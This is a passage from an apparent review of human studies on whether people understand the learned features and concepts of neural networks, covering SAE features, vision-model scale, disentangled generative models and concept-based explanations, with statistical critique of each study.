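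If a feature's score is the number of correct predictions out of 15, every score is between 13 and 15, so a single disagreement between the person and the model is large compared with the differences between features. The correlation between the person's scores and the model's is 0.74, so the model is only a moderately good guide to which features this person understands best.

The annotators in the real study may have seen a larger share of active texts. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the label is about round or circular shapes, and five of the 15 texts describe something round. (A sixth mentions the "eleventh round" of a competition, which isn't a shape.) If a third of all the texts were active, a judge who always answered "inactive" would be right only two thirds of the time, and 97.3 per cent agreement would be much more impressive.

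The correlation is also imprecise. If each annotator's figure is based on 30 features, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87. This is enough to distinguish clear features from incomprehensible ones, but perhaps not to rank similar SAEs. Four of the five methods that Jin and colleagues compared had average scores between 91.2 and 92.4 per cent, so their order could depend on who judges. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the more capable GPT-5 gave similar scores, but agreement between two related models is not evidence that people would agree with them.

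### Naming the concept and predicting its strength

There is less evidence about images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the procedure by Bills and colleagues to SAEs trained on image models. A program divides each image into 16 squares and writes a caption for each square. A language model reads the captions and a feature's activations, then writes a label for the feature. It then predicts the feature's activations for squares of other images, using only the label and those squares' captions.

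The researchers tested 27 combinations of SAE type, image model and dataset. The SAEs reconstructed the image models' representations well, but the average correlation between predicted and real activations was low, ranging from 0.02 to 0.43. The labels may partly explain the low correlations, since captions leave out much of what an image shows, and many labels used generic words.

To compare the model with people, the researchers ran a survey about two features, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants saw five images with the activation of each square marked as low, medium or high. They described the feature, then predicted the activations in ten other images. The survey took 25 minutes on average, even with only two features.

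Most participants correctly named branches and water, but they did not fully know what made the features more or less active. Their predictions of the activations correlated only moderately with the real values. The average correlation was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. One participant wrote that they could not tell medium from high activations.

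Images that were easier for the language model also tended to be easier for people. The correlation was 0.62, but it was based on 14 images and had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. Both the model and the participants did better on water than on branches, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between these two features rather than between individual images.

The survey probably also overestimates how well people do. The researchers analysed only 16 of the 21 participants, after removing those who gave missing or very vague descriptions of both features, such as "I don't know". Removing them makes sense for checking a language model against attentive people, but some of them may have tried to describe the features and been unable to.

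The feature was not active at all in six of the 20 test images. The language model correctly identified four of these six, and seven of the 16 participants identified all or almost all of them. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the other participants.

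## Are the concepts of more capable models easier to understand?

People have not understood the concepts of larger and more accurate image models any better, and in several comparisons they understood them worse. There were reasons to expect the opposite. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, possibly because they rely on more of the same cues. A larger model also has more units, so it might need less superposition and could give more concepts a unit of their own.

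### Nine models and no gain from scale

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this expectation with the task in which people choose between a strongly and a weakly activating photograph. Their nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. In two pairs of models with the same architecture, one model was trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs and the other on 400 million captioned images.

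The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, whichever model the units came from. No model did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the most recent architectures did slightly worse. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, with no visible relation to how well people understood the units. With synthetic images as references instead, people's scores fell as the models' accuracy rose.

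The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points between two models, which the researchers considered large enough to matter in practice. The study could have missed a smaller effect of scale. The order of models with similar scores also means little, because people can partly solve this task by elimination, which is easier for some models than for others.

Training data had one effect that was not visible in the averages. In the two models trained on 400 million images, people understood later layers better than early ones. This difference was much smaller in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. More data may therefore make some layers easier to understand and others harder.

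Even 80 per cent is a generous estimate of people's understanding, because the test photographs came from the two extremes of each unit's activation range. For two models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic references they were close to chance. Units that were easy to understand in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

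### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Using human participants to test whole networks is too expensive. The researchers estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program do the task instead. The program used an existing measure of visual similarity to choose the test photograph that most resembled one of the strongly activating references. Its choices matched people's fairly well for early layers of ResNet-50, but not for later ones.

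*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) improved on this with DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to fit human judgements. The program compares both test photographs with both sets of references. Suppose the wheel unit's test photographs show a truck, which activates it strongly, and a field of corn, which doesn't. The average similarities might be as follows (these numbers are invented):

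| Test photograph | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Corn | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The truck leans towards the strongly activating references by 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and the corn by 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10. The program turns the difference between these two numbers, $d = 0.40$, into a probability of choosing correctly:

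$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha d}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how confident the program is. With $\alpha = 5$, $p$ is 0.88. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. The researchers set $\alpha$ using 5 per cent of the units that people had judged in 2023, and fitted no other number to those data.

The automated scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's average scores across the models from 2023, and 0.80 with people's scores for individual units. Even a perfect method could have reached only about 0.82 for individual units, because each unit's human score came from only about 30 answers and was noisy.

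The researchers also tested the automated scores' predictions for units that people had not yet judged. From these units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. In the usual task, 236 participants did better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones. Results for the randomly chosen units that other people had judged in 2023 fell in between.

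With this method, Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. When a ResNet-50 was trained, its average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones.

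### What the automated score could not separate

The program can solve the task by elimination, just as people can. In the example, suppose uninformative images replace the strongly activating references, and the truck and the corn are equally similar to them, at 0.40. The truck then leans towards them by 0.10 and the corn by −0.05. The difference is 0.15, so the program still chooses correctly with a probability of 0.68, because the corn resembles the weakly activating references. A high correlation with people's scores can't rule out that the program relies on elimination, since people could use the same shortcut.

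The score also measures how alike a unit's photographs look, and they can look alike even if the network has learned nothing. The untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour.

A low score is ambiguous too. The best units scored about equally well in every model, and much of the difference between models came from a group of units that scored close to guessing. One of these low-scoring units might respond to one thing that people find obscure, or to several things that would each be obvious separately. Unit 1 in the four-unit layer described earlier would be hard to understand because it responds to wheels, cat faces and lettering, even though each is easy to recognize. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) addresses this by separately measuring how clear a set of exemplars is and whether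 it contains several distinct themes.

If more capable models rely more on superposition, comparing units would make them look harder to understand than they are. Comparing features would be fairer.

### Units or features

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, directly compared single units with dictionary features in three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 answers. They chose 80 units from each of two older networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and computed a dictionary of ten features from the whole layer's activations on those photographs. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which, like an SAE, rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions, but allows no negative numbers. They then kept the feature that was strongest in the most photographs.

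One group of participants saw photographs that strongly activated the units, and another saw photographs that strongly activated the corresponding features. Both groups then had to pick the new photograph that showed the same visual pattern. People did better with features in all the experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

The choice also changed which network looked easier to understand. ResNet-50 was clearly easier than VGG16 when people saw features, but not when they saw units. To find out why, the researchers measured how far each feature was spread over the layer's units:

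$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert v \rVert_1 / \lVert v \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of units, $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature's weights and $\lVert v \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. $H$ is 1 for a feature that consists of one unit and 0 for a feature with equal weights on all units. In the four-unit layer, the wheel concept has weights 1, 1, 0 and 0, so $H$ is (2 − 2/√2) / (2 − 1), or about 0.59. ResNet-50's features were spread over more units than VGG16's, which fits the idea that superposition had hidden how understandable ResNet-50's concepts were.

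The experiment tested only one feature from each dictionary of ten, chosen because it was dominant, so the other nine may be less clear. But *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a similar advantage for SAE features. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field looked at exemplars without knowing whether they belonged to a feature or a unit, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each set was interpretable. Both groups rated features higher than units in every layer. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

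Participants only rated how understandable something seemed and didn't have to predict anything, so these ratings are weaker evidence than the forced-choice results. Automated scores have been less consistent. Klindt and colleagues found directions in an early layer of ResNet-50 that scored higher than its units, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between a layer's units and its SAE features. The automated task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since Klindt and colleagues noticed that a program often gets nearly every answer right. On balance, the experiments with people suggest that features are easier to understand than units.

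### Six vision transformers compared by their features

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin et al., May 2026) compared six newer models by their SAE features. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised models, trained to predict image labels. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which learn from large collections of images without such labels and serve as a basis for many applications. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

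To compare features with similar functions across models, the researchers chose 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad category. They trained a simple classifier on each model's final representation and selected the three features that contributed most to its prediction for each photograph. Some features were selected for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 to 1,305 per model. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 participants who had passed attention and comprehension checks.

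In the localizability test, participants studied a feature's exemplars, heatmaps and synthetic image, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The score depends on how active the feature is at that pixel. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph's pixels that are no more active than the one clicked, and $p_\mu$ the share that are no more active than the average. A click on an above-average pixel scores

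$$s = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu},$$

and a click on a below-average pixel scores

$$s = 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \frac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu}.$$

Suppose the wheel feature is strongly active in a small part of a truck photograph, so that 80 per cent of the pixels have below-average activation. A participant who clicks on the edge of a tyre, at the 95th percentile of activation, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875. Someone who clicks on the cab, at the 60th percentile, scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.20/0.80 = 0.375.

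In the semanticity test, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One score, plausibility, is an automatic measure of how well the description matches the exemplars. The researchers computed it from small crops centred on the spot where the feature is most active, which helps more precise descriptions score higher. For one feature, "stingray" scored 0.26 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29, but the two scored the same with whole photographs. The other score, agreement, measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

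| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on all three measures of understanding. In the truck photograph, its localizability score of 86 would correspond to a click on a pixel more active than 94 per cent of the image, and DINOv2's score of 71 to a click on one more active than 88 per cent. The differences in plausibility are proportionally larger when measured from the baseline of 0.19 for mismatched descriptions rather than from 0. SigLIP scored 0.063 above this baseline and ViT-B scored 0.083 above it, so SigLIP's advantage over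 mismatched descriptions was about three quarters of ViT-B's.

Some researchers had treated DINOv2's features as a standard for interpretability. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last in localizability and agreement and second to last in plausibility. This result is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people whether a feature seems interpretable.

### What went together with understanding

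Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that might explain the differences. They measured each model's performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions), and grouping the parts of an image that belong to the same object. They also measured locality, how concentrated a feature's activity is within a photograph, using the formula for $H$ with pixels instead of units. A heatmap of 100 pixels has a locality of 0.89 if its activity is spread evenly over 4 of them, and 0.33 if it is spread evenly over 49.

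The remaining comparisons with people measured how much the parts of an image that the model relies on overlap with those that people look at, and how closely similarities in the model's representations match people's judgments of similarity (representational alignment). Fine-grained alignment concerns distinctions within a category, such as between two butterfly species, while coarse-grained alignment concerns broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass.

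The table gives the correlation of each property with the three measures of understanding across the six models.

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping parts of objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Looking where people look | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Fine-grained alignment (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
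| Coarse-grained alignment (THINGS dataset) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Only the correlations in the last two rows were statistically significant. The researchers concluded that how well people understand a model's features is unrelated to its capability, and that people understand features better when these are active in a small area and when the model groups things into broad categories as people do. They suggest that foundation models may have developed superhuman features, which are effective but hard for people to understand. They see DINOv3 as an encouraging exception because its training explicitly favours local features and people understood it better than DINOv2.

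### How much six models can show

The lack of significance in the 2026 study is poor evidence against a trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and localizability, because the study compared only six models. With so few, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The study's correlation of −0.48 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, so it is compatible with a strong trade-off, no relation or a moderate benefit. It is also close to the correlation that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models, where chance is not a plausible explanation. Their result concerned units and relied on an automated score, so it doesn't prove a trade-off for features.

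Comparing particular pairs of models gives better evidence. DINOv2 and SigLIP were about as accurate on ImageNet as CLIP, but their localizability was about 8 points lower, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The newer DINOv3 scored higher than DINOv2, and the larger ViT-B did better than ViT-S in localizability and agreement. Evidently, a model can become larger or more capable without becoming harder to understand.

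The positive findings are uncertain as well. The researchers reported 33 correlations between a property of the models and a measure of understanding, including those in their appendix, and one or two of these would be significant by chance. Seven were significant, the six in the table and one for a second measure of how compact a feature's activity is. But the three measures of understanding are so closely related that these seven amount to little more than two findings. After a strict correction for 33 tests, only the correlation between locality and plausibility remains significant. Measuring coarse-grained alignment on a second dataset gave weaker correlations, between 0.60 and 0.71, and none was significant.

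Locality has the stronger support. The scoring formula is unlikely to have created the relation, because it works against local features. Random clicks in the truck photograph would score only 0.35 on average, compared with 0.5 for a feature whose average activation is at the 50th percentile. Locality was also associated with better descriptions, which don't involve clicking. In 2023, however, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood the unit. The earlier study compared individual units and the later one compared averages for whole models, so both results could be true if something else about the models accounts for the difference. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with an objective that favours local features.

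The size of the gap between supervised and foundation models also depends on how the researchers measured where a feature was active. They made their heatmaps with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. When they scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, all the scores fell and some models changed rank.

| Localizability | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
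|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps from RISE | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Heatmaps from HSIC | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |

ViT-B was still first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP score low is therefore stronger than the evidence that foundation models in general do worse. The results for written descriptions were steadier. When the researchers rescored plausibility with six other models trained on images and text, both supervised models stayed ahead of all four foundation models every time.

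The choice of features may have favoured the supervised models. The researchers selected features for their importance in predicting ImageNet labels. Supervised models like these normally learn from such labels, which would encourage clear features in their final layer for things like a turtle's shell or a traffic light. A foundation model might represent the same object with several broader features that it also uses for other purposes, and the three most important ones could look vague on their own. Its clearest features might be for things that ImageNet has no label for, like the babies in the clusters described earlier, and the researchers would rarely have selected those.

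Part of the gap could still be real, because ImageNet's labels are human categories and training on them could produce features that people find easier to understand. But that advantage would come from the labels, so the lower scores of foundation models would not be evidence of superhuman features. Selecting features that are important for another task, such as segmentation or matching images with captions, would help separate these explanations.

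*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), also reports that foundation models score lower and that scores are more closely related to coarse-grained than to fine-grained alignment. All three researchers also worked on the larger study and used the same kind of test, so their paper is not an independent replication.

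## Can people use several learned concepts together to follow a model?

People can use several concepts together when there are few of them and each has a separate effect. But people have not done clearly better with concept explanations of image classifiers than with plain example images, and in one experiment they did far worse. A network combines many concepts to reach a single output, so someone who recognises that one unit responds to wheels and another to windows may still not know what the network does when both are active.

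### One control for each factor

A generative model works in the opposite direction to a classifier, computing an image or other item from a short representation, perhaps only five numbers. The representation is disentangled if each number, or dimension, controls only one factor of the data, such as the size of a shape.

Suppose a model draws a shape, and a person can change two of the model's dimensions with sliders A and B. In a disentangled model, A moves the shape to the right and B enlarges it, so the dimensions are easy to name. An entangled model can draw the same pictures, but its dimensions are not easy to name. Each step of A might move the shape right by 1 and enlarge it by 1, while each step of B moves it right by 1 and enlarges it by 2. To move the shape right by 2 without changing its size, a user of the disentangled model raises A by 2, while a user of the entangled model has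 to raise A by 4 and lower B by 2.

Researchers usually measure disentanglement by comparing a model's dimensions with the factors that generated the data. This requires artificial data with known factors, and it doesn't test whether people understand the dimensions.

### Matching a target with five sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this with people. In their task, a participant sees a starting item and a target from the same model. The participant moves sliders that control the starting item's dimensions, sees the item change, and tries to make it agree with the target by at least 90 per cent. This standard is strict, since two ten-pixel-wide squares that are one pixel out of line share 90 of the 110 pixels they cover and so agree by only 82 per cent. Participants could skip a target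 after 30 seconds of active effort.

The researchers used two artificial datasets with five factors each. The images in dSprites show a simple figure that varies in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines consists of curves that add a wave to a straight line:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

The factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

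For each dataset, fifteen crowdworkers tried to match five targets with each of three models, all of which had five dimensions. In the ground-truth model, the dimensions were the factors themselves. The second model was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress items into a few numbers and rebuild them, but isn't trained to make the numbers meaningful. The third was a variational autoencoder, which has an additional constraint that tends to separate the factors somewhat.

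| | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: disentanglement score (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| dSprites: targets matched | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Sinelines: disentanglement score (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Sinelines: targets matched | 34% | 63% | 83% |

People matched more targets when the model was more disentangled. In both datasets, the difference between the autoencoder and the ground truth is very unlikely to be due to chance, even after a strict correction for the researchers' 435 statistical tests.

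However, people can match a target without understanding the sliders. Some participants watched the agreement percentage and moved one slider at a time until the percentage stopped rising. One found this so easy that they could have held a conversation while doing it.

Disentanglement makes this blind search easier too. Suppose the mismatch in the two-slider example is the sum of the squared errors in position and size. A person who adjusts each slider once to minimize the mismatch reaches the target with the disentangled model, but gets only to A = 1 and B = −0.2 with the entangled one. Each further pass with the entangled model closes a tenth of the remaining distance to A = 4 and B = −2. The completion rates therefore partly reflect how easy a model is to search.

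Ross and colleagues considered a similar objection, but concluded that understanding mattered more. Their best evidence comes from ten students who thought aloud while using models of handwritten digits and could write labels for the sliders. One model had learned a separate control for the digit's identity from labelled examples. The students independently called this control "number", "digit" or "class", and several described another slider as rotation. Blind search would not lead people to agree on names. Few students could name any of the plain autoencoder's dimensions, and nobody claimed to understand even the easier model completely.

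The crowdworkers' results for digits probably understate the difference between these models. With ten sliders, they matched 71 per cent of the targets using the model with the digit control and 35 per cent using the autoencoder. But the researchers excluded anyone who matched none of their seven targets. This left 88 per cent of participants for the first model and 42 per cent for the second. Counting the excluded people as zeros lowers the rates to about 62 and 15 per cent.

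### Why single-dimension questions gave the wrong order

Ross and colleagues gave other participants a test that resembles the usual tests of units and features. These participants saw an item and said whether one of its dimensions was low, medium or high, with examples of each on the screen. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

On dSprites, people were right 75 per cent of the time with the ground-truth model and 61 per cent with the autoencoder. On Sinelines the order was reversed, with 65 per cent for the ground-truth model and 81 per cent for the autoencoder. The reversal could be chance, since its p-value of 0.003 is not significant after correcting for 435 tests. But the test clearly failed to detect the large difference seen when people used all the sliders together.

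The autoencoder was easy partly because its high examples sometimes all looked alike, and so did its low ones. Participants could compare pictures without forming any idea of what the dimension meant, a strategy that one of them called "blind trust" in "visual matching".

The ground-truth model was hard for a different reason. A person can know exactly what a dimension controls and still be unable to read its value from one curve. A wave with a phase near 0 looks almost the same as one with a phase near $2\pi$, because sine repeats, and a wave with an amplitude near zero looks nearly straight whatever its frequency. With sliders, a person can raise the amplitude first and then see what the frequency does.

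### How many concepts fit in one explanation?

Five sliders are manageable, but Ross and colleagues suspected that a hundred would exceed people's working memory unless only a few mattered at a time. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists methods that explained image classifiers with even more concepts, using between 112 and 1,197 labelled ones.

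In the kind of explanation they tested with people, each concept present in an image adds to or subtracts from a label's score:

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj} c_j.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ is in the image and 0 otherwise, and $w_{kj}$ is the concept's weight for label $k$. One explanation of the label "bedroom" has 37 concepts, including bed (4.2), windowpane (0.8) and coffee table (−1.5). A photograph containing only these three concepts has a score of 3.5. A person who overlooks the bed would calculate −0.7 and probably expect a different label.

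The study involved 125 crowdworkers in four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts they could see in each of ten photographs. The fourth group saw ten example images for each label instead. There were four possible labels, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
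| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the model's label | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row shows predictions that the researchers computed from the concepts each participant marked, not the participants' own guesses. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would produce the model's label, so perfect recognition would have scored 100 per cent. Errors in recognising concepts were the only reason the score fell to about 64 per cent.

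Concepts had no clear advantage over example images. The 4.8-point difference between the 8-concept group and the example group is small compared with the variation in scores. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −9 to 18 points. People also took less time with the example images.

Recognition may have dropped because participants looked less carefully, not because they reached a limit on what people can handle. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were 8, but only 1.4 seconds when there were 32.

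The researchers also asked how people would trade simplicity against correctness. Participants saw a bar chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts reproduced the model's label, then chose the explanation they preferred. A third chose 16 concepts, 28 per cent chose 8, and 21 per cent chose 32. Only 6 per cent chose 64, although some participants said correctness mattered most.

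Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based more on preference than on performance, since no participant had to use 64 concepts and predictions were about equally accurate with 8 and 32. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that a developer looking for a fault may accept a longer explanation.

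### One model and two explanations

Researchers find the weights in such an explanation by running the model on a probe dataset, a separate collection of images in which people have labelled the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and got very different results.

| Label | Main concepts with ADE20k | Main concepts with Pascal |
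|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

A reader could understand every word of both explanations and still get two different accounts of one classifier. Of 123 single units, 60 also received very different names from the two datasets. One was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

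The researchers suspect that the datasets' contents are responsible. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Explanations are also limited to concepts that people have labelled in the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, though few datasets have the necessary labels.

They found a further reason to doubt these explanations. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but a classifier that used a network's representation was worse at detecting each of these objects than at detecting bathrooms. If the network can't reliably detect a toilet, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms mainly by their toilets. The explanation may only list things often found in bathrooms.

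### Predicting a text classifier from its concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first estimates a set of named concepts and then predicts the label from those estimates alone. For a beer review, it might estimate whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance, aroma, palate and taste, and use the four estimates to predict whether the overall rating is above 3.

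The bottleneck doesn't have to make the model less accurate. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, a bottleneck model classified 88.3 per cent of beer reviews correctly, compared with 88.2 per cent for an ordinary classifier. But people have to choose and label the concepts in advance, and the model can't use any they leave out.

The researchers' own model, ECO-Concept, has a bottleneck of 20 concepts that it learns without such labels. During training, one language model summarises the passages that most activate a concept, and another uses the summary to mark matching words in other texts. A penalty then adjusts the concept so that it responds to the marked words. This encourages concepts that can be put into words, but across seven datasets, a language model found a clear meaning in only 60 to 85 per cent of the concepts.

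The researchers tested whether people could predict a classifier's output on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first labelled the texts themselves, then saw an explanation from one of four methods and predicted the output. The researchers also ran an intruder test with four texts in each question.

| | Beer: intruder found | Beer: output predicted | News: intruder found | News: output predicted |
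|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 80.8% | – | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 48.3% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 75.0% | 98.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

The methods rank in the same order on the intruder test and the prediction test, apart from one tie. So methods with more recognisable concepts also seem to help people predict the model's outputs. But the relation is loose, since with ProtoTEx people found the intruder only half the time for beer reviews, yet predicted 95 per cent of the outputs.

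The small differences between methods mean little. Three people judged each of the 20 texts, giving 60 predictions per method and dataset. ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one correct prediction on the beer dataset and two on the news dataset.

People may also have predicted the output without understanding the concepts. The explanations showed how much each concept contributed to the possible labels, so a participant could choose the label with more support. A stricter test would have people study explanations of some texts and then predict the model's output on new texts without explanations.

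People did not always become more confident when their predictions improved. With ECO-Concept's explanations of beer reviews, accuracy rose by more than 17 points, but average confidence fell slightly, from 4.52 to 4.45. For news articles, confidence rose slightly, from 4.44 to 4.55. People also rated ECO-Concept's concepts highest for consistency, clarity, relevance and comprehensibility.

### Finding what a classifier relies on

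*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether concepts help people discover a model's biases. The study used generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks, and they were more often red when leg position made the two animals hard to tell apart. The classifier learned to use all three attributes.

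The researchers confirmed this by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the legs reversed the classifier's decision in 41.7 per cent of cases, compared with 7.1 per cent for colour, 3.9 for block shape and 2.6 for the background. Although the rates for shape and background were similar, changing the shape tended to move the output in a consistent direction, while changing the background had a random effect.

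In the main study, 240 people each saw 50 images presented in one of three ways. One group saw the simplest presentation, a grid of examples sorted by the classifier's output, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". Another group saw counterfactuals, versions of an image altered to make the classifier favour one animal or the other. The third group saw five automatically extracted concepts, each illustrated by images with highlighted regions. All participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for the 192 participants included in the analysis.

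| | Legs (relevant) | Colour (relevant) | Shape (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) | Posture (irrelevant) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example grid | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Guessing would produce 50 per cent, so the concepts misled people. More than four in five participants in that group wrongly thought the background was relevant, and more than half thought the legs were irrelevant.

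Their comments suggest why. Many expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighted region often covered the whole animal, so it could not show whether colour, shape or posture mattered. One participant who saw the animal highlighted wrote that the reason could be "color, shape or rotation".

The extracted concepts also correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34), so even someone who understood them perfectly might have answered badly. The result is strong evidence against this way of extracting and displaying concepts, but a method that isolated colour from shape could do better. The researchers excluded 21 of the 80 people in the concept group and 9 of the 80 in the grid group, mainly for serious misunderstandings. These exclusions are unlikely to explain the concept group's low score, because they would tend to raise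 its average.

Only 59 per cent of people who used the example grid noticed that colour mattered, compared with 82 per cent of those who saw counterfactuals. In all three groups, people often dismissed colour because each animal came in both red and blue, though a colour can influence a classifier even if it is only more common in one animal. Counterfactuals made the effect of colour easier to see, but they also changed the background slightly, and some participants thought the background affected the classifier's decision. The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

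### Finding and correcting errors

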